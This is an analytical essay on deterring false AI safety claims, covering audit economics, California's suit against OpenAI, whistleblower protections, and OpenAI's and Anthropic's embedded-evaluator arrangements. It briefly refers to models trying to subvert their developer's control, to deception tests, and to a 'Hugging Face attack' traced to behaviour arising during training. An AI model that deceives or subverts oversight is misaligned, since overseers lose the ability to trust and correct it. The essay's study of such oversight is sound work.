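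OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would keep doing so.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company knew its statement was untrue. An honest error can therefore lead to a penalty, an outcome that SB 53's good-faith exception is meant to prevent.

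California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. Surrendering profits could matter more than the $2,500 penalty. If courts regularly took away the profits from misleading safety claims, the gain-forfeited version of the model would apply to developers, and even a small penalty could deter them if audits were frequent enough. But the state would have to show which profits came from the violations, and it is hard to estimate how much OpenAI earned by appearing more careful than it was.

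The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted a million misled users, they could owe $5 billion. The higher figure is conceivable because California courts have counted very large numbers of violations before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 marketing communications.

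No court had ruled on the allegations against OpenAI when Bonta discussed the case in his newsletter on 22 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no step beyond the filing. Other developers therefore can't yet use the case to estimate F. They can learn from it only that a company whose safeguards fail in public may have to defend what it said about them.

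## Leniency for developers that admit a failure

In the running example, a developer that admits its product is unsafe gives up only the gain. In reality, investors may also sell their shares, customers may leave, and lawyers may use the admission in court, as California is doing in its case against OpenAI.

Write R for the cost of an admission beyond the lost gain. An honest developer with an unsafe product now gets −R instead of 0, so lying pays if (1 − p)G − pF > −R. The deterrence threshold becomes

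p = (G + R)/(G + F).

With R at 5, the threshold is 15/50, or 0.3. The regulator has to audit 24 of the 80 honest claims instead of 16, although the gain and the penalty are unchanged. To bring the threshold back to 0.2, it would have to raise the penalty from 40 to 65.

| Extra cost of admitting (R) | Threshold if a caught liar forfeits the gain | Threshold if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (a reward) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
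| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 1 | none is enough |

The threshold audit probability is a developer's loss from admitting a failure divided by its loss from being exposed. *Optimal Monitoring to Implement Clean Technologies When Pollution Is Random* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2007) finds the same ratio for pollution taxes. In its model, a firm pays a tax on the emissions it reports and a larger penalty on any hidden emissions an inspector finds. If the tax is 10 per tonne and the penalty is 50, an inspection probability of 0.2 is enough to keep reports honest.

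If a regulator misjudges R, its audits can fail to deter any unsafe developer from lying. Suppose it has committed to auditing 21% of claims, which is enough if admitting a failure has a payoff of 0, but hostile press coverage lowers that payoff to −5. Lying has an expected payoff of −0.5, so all 20 unsafe developers lie. The regulator's loss rises from 0.34 to 3.58 per developer.

Harsh treatment of admissions does give developers a stronger reason to make their products safe. A developer that could fix its product for 12 would do so if the penalty for admitting a failure were 5, because the fix would be worth 15 to it. Without the penalty, the fix would be worth only 10, and the developer would withdraw the product instead. The regulator therefore wants some penalty for admissions, but not one so large that, at its audit rate, developers would rather hide failures.

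### The same deterrence with fewer audits

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much to fine someone who confesses to a harmful act. In their model, people gain different amounts from the act. An inspector examines people at random and fines those who committed it.

Suppose there are 100 factories, the fine for polluting is 50 and the inspection probability is 0.2. Polluting then costs 10 on average, so the 30 factories that gain more than 10 from it pollute. The inspector makes 20 visits. Now suppose a factory can confess, pay 10 and avoid inspection. Polluting still costs 10, so the same 30 factories pollute. They all confess, because the model assumes that people who are indifferent tell the truth (a charge of 9.99 would make confessing strictly cheaper). The inspector then visits only a fifth of the other 70, or 14.

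Kaplow and Shavell prove that, for any inspection policy without self-reporting, there is a scheme of this kind that produces the same behaviour and costs less to enforce, as long as handling confessions is free. The scheme also replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain payment, which benefits people who dislike risk. With self-reporting, some enforcement is worthwhile however expensive inspections are, because when the inspection probability and the charge are both tiny, almost everyone commits the act and confesses, which leaves hardly anyone to inspect.

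The discount for confessing has to be large. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the reduced fine can be at most a fifth of the full one, and a violator who knew the odds would not confess for a discount of a third. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. They added that some violators underestimate the risk, don't realise they have broken a rule or know that their own chance of being caught by an inspector is low.

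Confessions also take work to process. In the factory example, if an inspection costs 2, each confession saves 0.4 in inspections. But the authority has to collect a payment from every polluter instead of one in five. If each collection costs more than 0.5, the extra collections cost more than the confessions save. Arun Malik independently reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in a model where penalties are costly to collect and inspectors make mistakes. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo summarise his finding as that self-reporting doesn't necessarily make regulation cheaper under those conditions.

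Self-reporting also leads more firms to clean up the harm they cause. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, considered harms that a firm can still clean up. Without self-reporting, only firms that are caught do so, so in the example self-reporting would raise the number that clean up from six of the 30 polluters to all 30. In a 2001 paper, Innes added that a firm that intends to confess has no reason to spend money on hiding the violation.

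Self-reporting does not guarantee better compliance. When a regulator deters one more firm under self-reporting, that firm joins the group it has to audit, so extra deterrence can become more expensive and the regulator may settle for less of it. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) finds that the outcome depends on competition. If an audit costs the same for a large firm as for a small one, self-reporting lowers the best level of compliance in concentrated markets and raises it in competitive ones. If audits of larger firms cost more, the pattern reverses. Society is better off with self-reporting in either case, because it saves on enforcement. Frontier AI is a concentrated market, and auditing a large developer probably costs more than auditing a small one, in which case self-reporting would raise the best level of compliance.

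### Why the discount must shrink

A developer that discovers a fault may be able to repair it quietly before the next audit. If the penalty for admitting the fault is the same next month as it is today, the developer loses nothing by waiting and might not need to admit it at all. The developer will therefore keep quiet until the audit is almost due.

To prevent this, the charge must rise fast enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance each month of fixing the fault unnoticed, and the charge for admitting it today is 10. Next month's charge must be at least 10/0.95, or 10.5, and the charge after eleven months must be at least 17.6. The rising lump sum in Achim and Knoepfle's model has the same effect. A reward can also discourage waiting if it shrinks over time. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes research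 by Peng Sun of Duke University, who found that the most efficient way to uncover violations was to pay firms for reporting them, with payments that decrease between inspections. The payment would have to be smaller than the cost of causing a violation, or firms would break the rules to collect it.

The discount should also fall as the regulator gathers evidence. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police know little and a small one for someone they have almost caught. In the running example, a developer that learns it will certainly be audited expects to lose 40 by sticking to its lie. If the regulator still let it confess without penalty at that point, every unsafe developer would lie first and confess only if selected for an audit.

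### The EPA's Audit Policy

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced fines for companies that disclose their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine (F in the running example). If it found the violation in some other way, that part is cut by 75%. The company must come forward before the agency or someone else would have found the problem, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule (G in the example).

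Achim and Knoepfle point out that disclosers also get a pause in inspections until they are back in compliance, much as in their model.

The policy has attracted many disclosures. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the disclosed violations with those that the EPA's ordinary enforcement detected. The disclosed ones were typically minor and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions, so they questioned the agency's claims of success. Companies may be disclosing few serious violations because the EPA can waive only its own penalties. Neighbours may still sue a company that admits to a serious leak, so its R stays high.

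In 2011, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reported that facilities which had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The EPA had meanwhile shifted inspections away from these facilities, and the results suggest that this was justified. But companies choose whether to disclose, and those that do may already be getting better managed, so the study can't show that leniency caused the improvement. In an earlier paper, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Leniency therefore seems to work alongside audits but to be a poor replacement for them.

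### Developers that prefer not to know

A penalty for knowingly false claims gives developers a reason not to find out whether their products are safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its product is unsafe, and can find out with a test that costs 1. If it tests and reports the result honestly, it has an 80% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing, so its average payoff after the cost of the test is 8 − 1 = 7. If it skips the test and sincerely says it believes the product is safe, it earns 10.

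More frequent audits don't make testing worthwhile for the developer. An audit before release can stop an unsafe product, but a developer that hasn't tested hasn't lied, so it pays no penalty. Ignorance is worth 9.6 to the developer at an audit probability of 0.2. Even when an audit is certain, ignorance is worth 8, which is better than paying for the test. If the developer also loses something by admitting a failure, the test is even less attractive, because only a developer that has tested has anything to admit.

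Economists have studied the same problem in the sale of goods. Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that sellers who may withhold bad results have an extra incentive to look for information, since they can advertise a good result and stay silent about a bad one. This works only if buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has run the test. In 2012 Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell extended the idea to product risks. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms know, but it may also lead firms to find out less, so voluntary disclosure is sometimes better for society. The difference between the two rules disappears if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they knew of the risk. If the untested developer in the example had to pay for a harm of 20, ignorance would be worth only 10 − 4 = 6, and it would run the test. Liability for honest errors can therefore give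 a developer a reason to check its claims, even though a penalty can't deter it from making a false claim that it believes.

The more direct remedy is to require the test and audit whether the developer ran it. If a missing test also carries a penalty of 40, an audit probability of about 0.07 is enough to make testing worthwhile. The regulator already needs to audit more often than that to deter lying. A missing test should also be easier to spot than a falsified result.

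However, a duty to test that doesn't specify the test would encourage developers to use weak ones. With a test that finds only a quarter of faults, the developer would have a fault to report 5% of the time instead of 20%. The regulator therefore has to specify what the test must cover. This matters for AI because developers can test a model before adding safeguards, which shows what someone could do with it if the safeguards failed, or afterwards, which shows how well the safeguards work. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published reports of six companies and found that they rarely covered both versions.

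Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, even though customers could remove those safeguards by training the model further. Anthropic reported on a version of Claude that seldom refused requests but didn't report how the finished product performed. Meta described its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 publicly in a single sentence and didn't make clear which version it had tested. Of the four, only OpenAI, in its report on o1, gave results with and without safeguards. These models are now old, and nothing in the review suggests that the companies were avoiding bad news on purpose. But a developer that never tests its model without safeguards can truthfully say that it has seen no evidence of danger. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require both sets of results, with the details going to approved government bodies where publication would be risky.

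### Good faith and reporting deadlines

The state laws on frontier AI all ban false or misleading statements but exempt those made in good faith, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An exemption that required only sincere belief would protect a developer that didn't know its claim was false because it had skipped the tests. California's exemption is narrower because the statement must also have been reasonable in the circumstances, and a court could find it unreasonable to vouch for a model that nobody had tested.

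American courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. A developer that cancelled a test after an alarming early result might meet that description, but one that never planned the test probably wouldn't.

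Illinois comes closer to requiring the tests themselves. Large developers there must publish a safety framework, review their risk assessments before releasing a model and, from 2028, pay for an annual independent audit of whether they complied. The auditor can therefore check whether the promised tests took place. But each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that prefers not to know about failures can commit to less testing.

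The same laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, California and Illinois allow only 24 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to another law firm, Cooley. This wording prevents a developer from delaying a report by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion from what it knows. But a developer could still monitor its systems so loosely that it never learns the facts, and only a duty to monitor, which an auditor can check, would prevent that.

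A deadline is a crude version of the rising charge. A developer faces no added penalty for waiting until the 72 hours run out, and then it faces one for reporting late. If the penalty for a late report is the same as the penalty for none, a developer that has missed the deadline does best to stay silent and hope the failure isn't discovered. Illinois has a fine that grows by $1,000 a day, but it applies to developers that fail to file or correct their disclosure statements. Wilson Sonsini's summary includes no such fine for incident reports. Since penalties depend on severity, a court could still impose a smaller penalty on a developer that came forward late, but the developer can't count on it.

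Confidentiality can make reporting less damaging to the developer. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which should lower R by keeping the reports from competitors and journalists. However, customers also learn less about the incident.

### Employees as a source of reports

An audit isn't the only way for a false claim to come out, because a company can rarely lie about its tests without some of its staff knowing. Suppose an employee would expose a false claim before release with probability w, whether or not the regulator audits it. The liar then escapes only if both the audit and the employees fail to expose it, so deterrence requires

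1 − (1 − p)(1 − w) = 0.2.

If w, the chance that at least one insider reports the lie, is 0.1, the regulator needs to audit only 11% of claims. If w reaches 0.2, it needs no audits at all. When ten people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting the lie, w is 0.18 and the regulator can audit as few as 2% of claims. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, it has to audit 12%. A developer can also lower w by telling fewer people. At Boeing, four authorized representatives knew of the simulator result that the FAA never heard about. If each had a 2% chance of reporting it, w would have been less than 0.08.

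Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where the government is often the customer and employees who expose fraud against it can claim a share of the money recovered. Most employees whose names became known said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

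California's law on frontier AI protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. It bars retaliation, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and lets employees sue. Illinois has similar protections, though only its attorney general can enforce the act. Connecticut adopted comparable rules in 2026. These laws do little for an employee who took part in the deception and fears punishment for it. Angelucci and Han note that leniency schemes are common for companies but rare for such employees.

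### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers: Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on making models act as people intend. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of passing some of it to an outside AI safety organisation. The reports identified neither the information nor the recipient, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

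Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three also published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material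 before sharing it, and that the company's handling of the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes and was completing contracts with outside assessors. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a critical commentary, notes that OpenAI also didn't say whether it had told the researchers what the breach was. OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

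These accounts don't establish who is right, and neither side claims that the researchers had exposed a false safety claim. A developer has good reason to control what its staff pass on, since it will be reluctant to admit outside evaluators if confidential material leaks through them. But even if OpenAI's decision was justified, employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might end their careers will say less to every evaluator. That lowers w and makes audits less thorough, because evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look. Written rules on what employees may share would reduce the damage, and so would explaining which rule the three researchers had broken.

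The whistleblower laws may not help in a case like this. California's law protects employees who report to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't mention private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who suspects that a safety claim is false has clearer protection when talking to the government than to the auditor.

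## When the auditor has interests of its own

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor reports whatever it finds. In many industries, however, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a client.

Write h for the chance that an auditor who discovers a false claim reports it. An audit then exposes a false claim with probability dh, and lying stops paying when

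pdh = G/(G + F) = 0.2.

Suppose audits discover 80% of the false claims they examine. If auditors always report what they discover, the regulator needs an audit probability of 0.25 to deter lying. If they report half of what they discover, the required probability rises to 0.5, and if they report a quarter, the regulator must have every claim audited. If they report less than a quarter, no audit frequency deters lying.

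Letting developers choose their auditors makes matters worse than the auditors' average honesty would suggest. Suppose nine auditors in ten are honest and the tenth hides everything. If a regulator assigned auditors at random, h would be 0.9. If developers choose, those with something to hide will all look for the dishonest auditor, and for them h is zero.

### How often to check the auditor

The usual remedy is a *back-check*, a second inspection that tests whether the first auditor reported truthfully. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth the same amount in future profit, and loses any client it reports. If it hides a false claim, it keeps all n clients unless a back-check exposes it, in which case it loses its licence and all of them. Write b for the chance of a back-check. Telling the truth leaves the auditor with n − 1 clients and hiding the claim leaves it with (1 − b)n on average,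 so the truth pays if

b ≥ 1/n.

The regulator needs to back-check one report in five from an auditor with five clients. If back-checks miss a fifth of the false reports they examine, the share rises to one in four. In the running example, with perfect audits and back-checks that cost as much as audits, the committed regulator's cost would rise from 0.32 to 0.38 per developer. An auditor with one client is much harder to control. It loses that client whether it tells the truth or a back-check exposes its false report, so the regulator needs a further penalty, such as a fine.

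A developer can also offer more than repeat business. Exposure would cost it G + F, or 50 in the running example. If back-checks are perfect, a false clean report saves the developer 50 with probability 1 − b. The auditor, meanwhile, expects to lose bD, where D is everything it loses when caught. There is room for a bribe that leaves both better off unless

b ≥ (G + F)/(G + F + D).

If an auditor loses 15 when caught, the regulator has to back-check 77% of clean reports. For that rate to fall to 20%, the auditor's loss would have to be 200, far more than most small firms could pay. Doubling the developer's penalty raises the largest bribe the developer would offer, which raises the back-check rate from 77% to 86%. But the regulator then needs fewer audits, so the number of back-checks per 100 developers still falls, from about 12 to 8.

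### Collusion and the second auditor

Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied bribery of this kind in 1993. In their model, the owners of a company can't observe how well its manager is doing. They can use an internal auditor, who is cheap but may collude with the manager, or an external one, who is honest but expensive. They can also use both, bringing in the external auditor occasionally to deter the internal one from colluding.

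Using both auditors saves money only if the honest one back-checks a small enough fraction of the cheap one's reports. Suppose that an audit costs 1 with the cheap auditor and 4 with the honest one, and that deterrence takes 16 audits. Sending only the honest auditor costs 64. Sending the cheap one every time and back-checking a fraction b of its reports costs 16(1 + 4b), which is less than 64 only if b is below 0.75. If a caught auditor loses 15, the required back-check rate is 0.77, so the regulator should use only the honest auditor. If it loses 50, the required rate is 0.5 and using both costs 48.

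A second auditor can help even if it is corruptible too. Kofman and Lawarrée showed in 1996 that a firm's owners can put two such auditors in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by reporting what the other conceals. Suppose the regulator sends two auditors to the same developer and pays 30 to either one that proves a false claim the other has hidden. The developer must pay each auditor at least 30 to stay silent, and the total of 60 is more than the 50 it would lose if exposed. If there were only one auditor, offered the same reward, the developer could bribe it with between 30 and 50.

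This fails if the auditors can collude, which is easier when they work together regularly. A second auditor also adds little if the developer decides what both see. The reward must depend on proof, or auditors will be tempted to invent faults.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from an experiment in Gujarat, separate from the one on inspections. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who measured its pollution during three visits a year. Hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, although they had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing one properly would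 have cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report what happened when they changed the system for two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly selected half of them. At those plants, they made four changes:

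- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent a technical agency to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would cover.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

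The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants, which showed how truthful the ordinary audits were.

For particulates, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit when 59% were. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, many of them just below it. Even if every particulate violation they reported was real, they exposed only about 12% of the violators. At that detection rate, lying is still worthwhile in the running example even if every claim is audited.

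At the plants with the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The result also counts against the idea, which Duflo and colleagues take from the psychologist Max Bazerman, that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients can't be impartial however they are paid.

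The plants responded by polluting less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every selected plant got all of them. Random assignment meant that a plant could no longer dismiss an honest auditor. The higher fee paid for real measurements and increased the income auditors would lose along with their certificates. Back-checks could catch false reports, and accuracy pay gave auditors a financial reason to report correctly. Comparing the two years suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomised. Testing all sixteen combinations would have left only about 30 plants for each.

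In theory, the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee has no client to please, but it earns most by skipping the visit and making up the numbers, so central payment needs back-checks. Without central payment, back-checks would have to outweigh whatever the plant could offer the auditor. Another regulator would therefore be taking a risk if it copied only the cheapest part of the package.

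### Rewarding auditors for what they catch

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, argue that paying auditors for each unsafe developer they expose would undermine the auditing the payments were meant to encourage. They model a "regulatory market", a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield under which AI companies must hire private regulators licensed by the government.

Each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. Investing lowers its payoff by 1, but a regulator that doesn't invest never detects anything. AI companies see this choice before they decide how to behave. They are racing each other to a valuable new product, and neglecting safety makes them faster but risks a disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company makes it slow down. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when their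 regulator can detect violations. In this evolutionary model, companies and regulators tend to copy whichever strategies have been doing well.

Suppose good methods cost a regulator 1 and catch 60% of unsafe companies, and the government pays a bounty of 3 for each one caught. While companies are unsafe, a regulator that invests in these methods earns 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 on average, and one that doesn't earns nothing. Once companies notice and start behaving safely, there is nobody to catch, and a regulator that invests loses 1. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to neglecting safety. A public regulator that decides case by case has the same problem, because it also loses its reason to keep looking once companies have been deterred.

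Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays each regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. With a payment of 3, a regulator that invests earns 2 even if all its companies are safe. One that doesn't invest will face unsafe companies, miss their violations and lose its payment.

This works only if the government finds out about the misses. If it discovers them with probability y, a regulator that doesn't invest still earns 3(1 − y) on average. Investing earns more only if y is above one third. The government therefore needs its own way of checking companies, and Bova and colleagues accept that vigilant incentives require it to keep a strong monitoring capacity.

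The payment can also be too generous. When an AI system poses little risk and skipping precautions would greatly speed up its development, effective regulators slow down companies that society would rather see move quickly. Bova and colleagues found that when the size of the risk is unknown, a regulatory market balances the harm of delay against the risk of disaster better than direct government regulation does.

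The model leaves out some of the problems that arose in Gujarat. It matches each company with a regulator, so a company can't choose a lenient one. Companies in the model can see how good their regulator is, but a real regulator might find it easier to look thorough than to be thorough. Companies choose only how safely to behave, so none makes a false claim about its safety. The model gives a good reason not to rely on bounties, but it is little help in working out how to keep an auditor honest when its client offers it something in return.

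### Public bodies, private verifiers and insurers

A public inspectorate doesn't depend on the developer for business. The law can also give it powers to demand documents and question staff, which a private auditor has only if the developer agrees. The main objection is that governments struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier AI, because developers pay far more. An agency without enough experts may come to depend on the developer's own staff, as the FAA depended on Boeing's for most of the 737 MAX's certification. Its inspectors may also hope to work for the developer one day. And a government that wants its own country's companies to win the AI race may not welcome bad news about them.

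Licensed private verifiers can pay more and specialise. If they compete, they have a reason to invent better tests, which is the main attraction of a regulatory market. But they may compete by being lenient instead, as auditors apparently did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where Strobl and Xia compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. A government can reduce this problem by assigning and paying the verifiers itself, but then it has to judge the quality of their work.

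An insurer has the most direct reason to find out the truth, because it pays if the product causes harm. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. For AI, the problem is that an insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond its policy limit. Suppose an audit costs 2 and an undetected false claim leads to harm of 2,000. A regulator that counts all of that harm will pay for the audit even if only one claim in a thousand is false. An insurer that has promised to pay at most 50 will do so only if at least one in 25 is false. It will also ignore harm to people who couldn't successfully sue. Insurers are therefore better suited to auditing for common, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that the state laws on frontier AI mainly address.

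These roles can also be combined, as in Gujarat, where private firms did the audits but the plants no longer chose or paid them. This seems the most promising model for AI, since it uses private expertise without making auditors depend on the companies they assess.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Frontier developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements covering four organisations.

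Apollo Research will have six people spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developer's control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR intends to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

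According to ITPro, OpenAI says the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. The terms for individual assessors give them less access than an employee has. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff can ask for more access as they go and that OpenAI will decide whether to grant it.

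The rules on interviews are stricter still. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement of this rule, which also lets Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. An employee who knew of a false claim could hardly tell Apollo without OpenAI finding out, so the interviews do little to raise the chance that an insider exposes a lie.

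OpenAI can ask for redactions before the assessors publish. Transluce controls the rest of its report, but it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI makes a false claim about an internal model, the committee may learn the truth, but the chance that this audit will expose the claim publicly is zero.

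The assessors' right to describe what OpenAI refused them is useful because a refusal can be evidence of a hidden fault. Suppose 20% of developers are hiding a serious fault and refuse 60% of requests for the relevant evidence, while the rest refuse 10% for ordinary commercial reasons. A refusal then raises the chance that the developer is hiding something from 20% to 60%. A reader can draw this conclusion only if the assessor reports the refusal and explains what it asked for.

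The agreements address some of the auditors' own interests. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI but no other payment, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. But an unpaid assessor may still value its access. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI has yet to agree to the details, and criticizing OpenAI could put that assessment at risk. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

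Critics concentrated on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a research group called Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. It also noted OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

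OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. His view seems fair. These assessments could find honest mistakes that OpenAI has overlooked, which is what most of them are for. If OpenAI were deliberately hiding something, they would be much less likely to catch it, because the company controls so much of what the assessors see.

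### Anthropic's commitment

Anthropic had made the commitment first, in a September 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Later that month it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", with details still to be settled. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it may be reluctant to upset a leading developer.

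The arrangement with METR goes further. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

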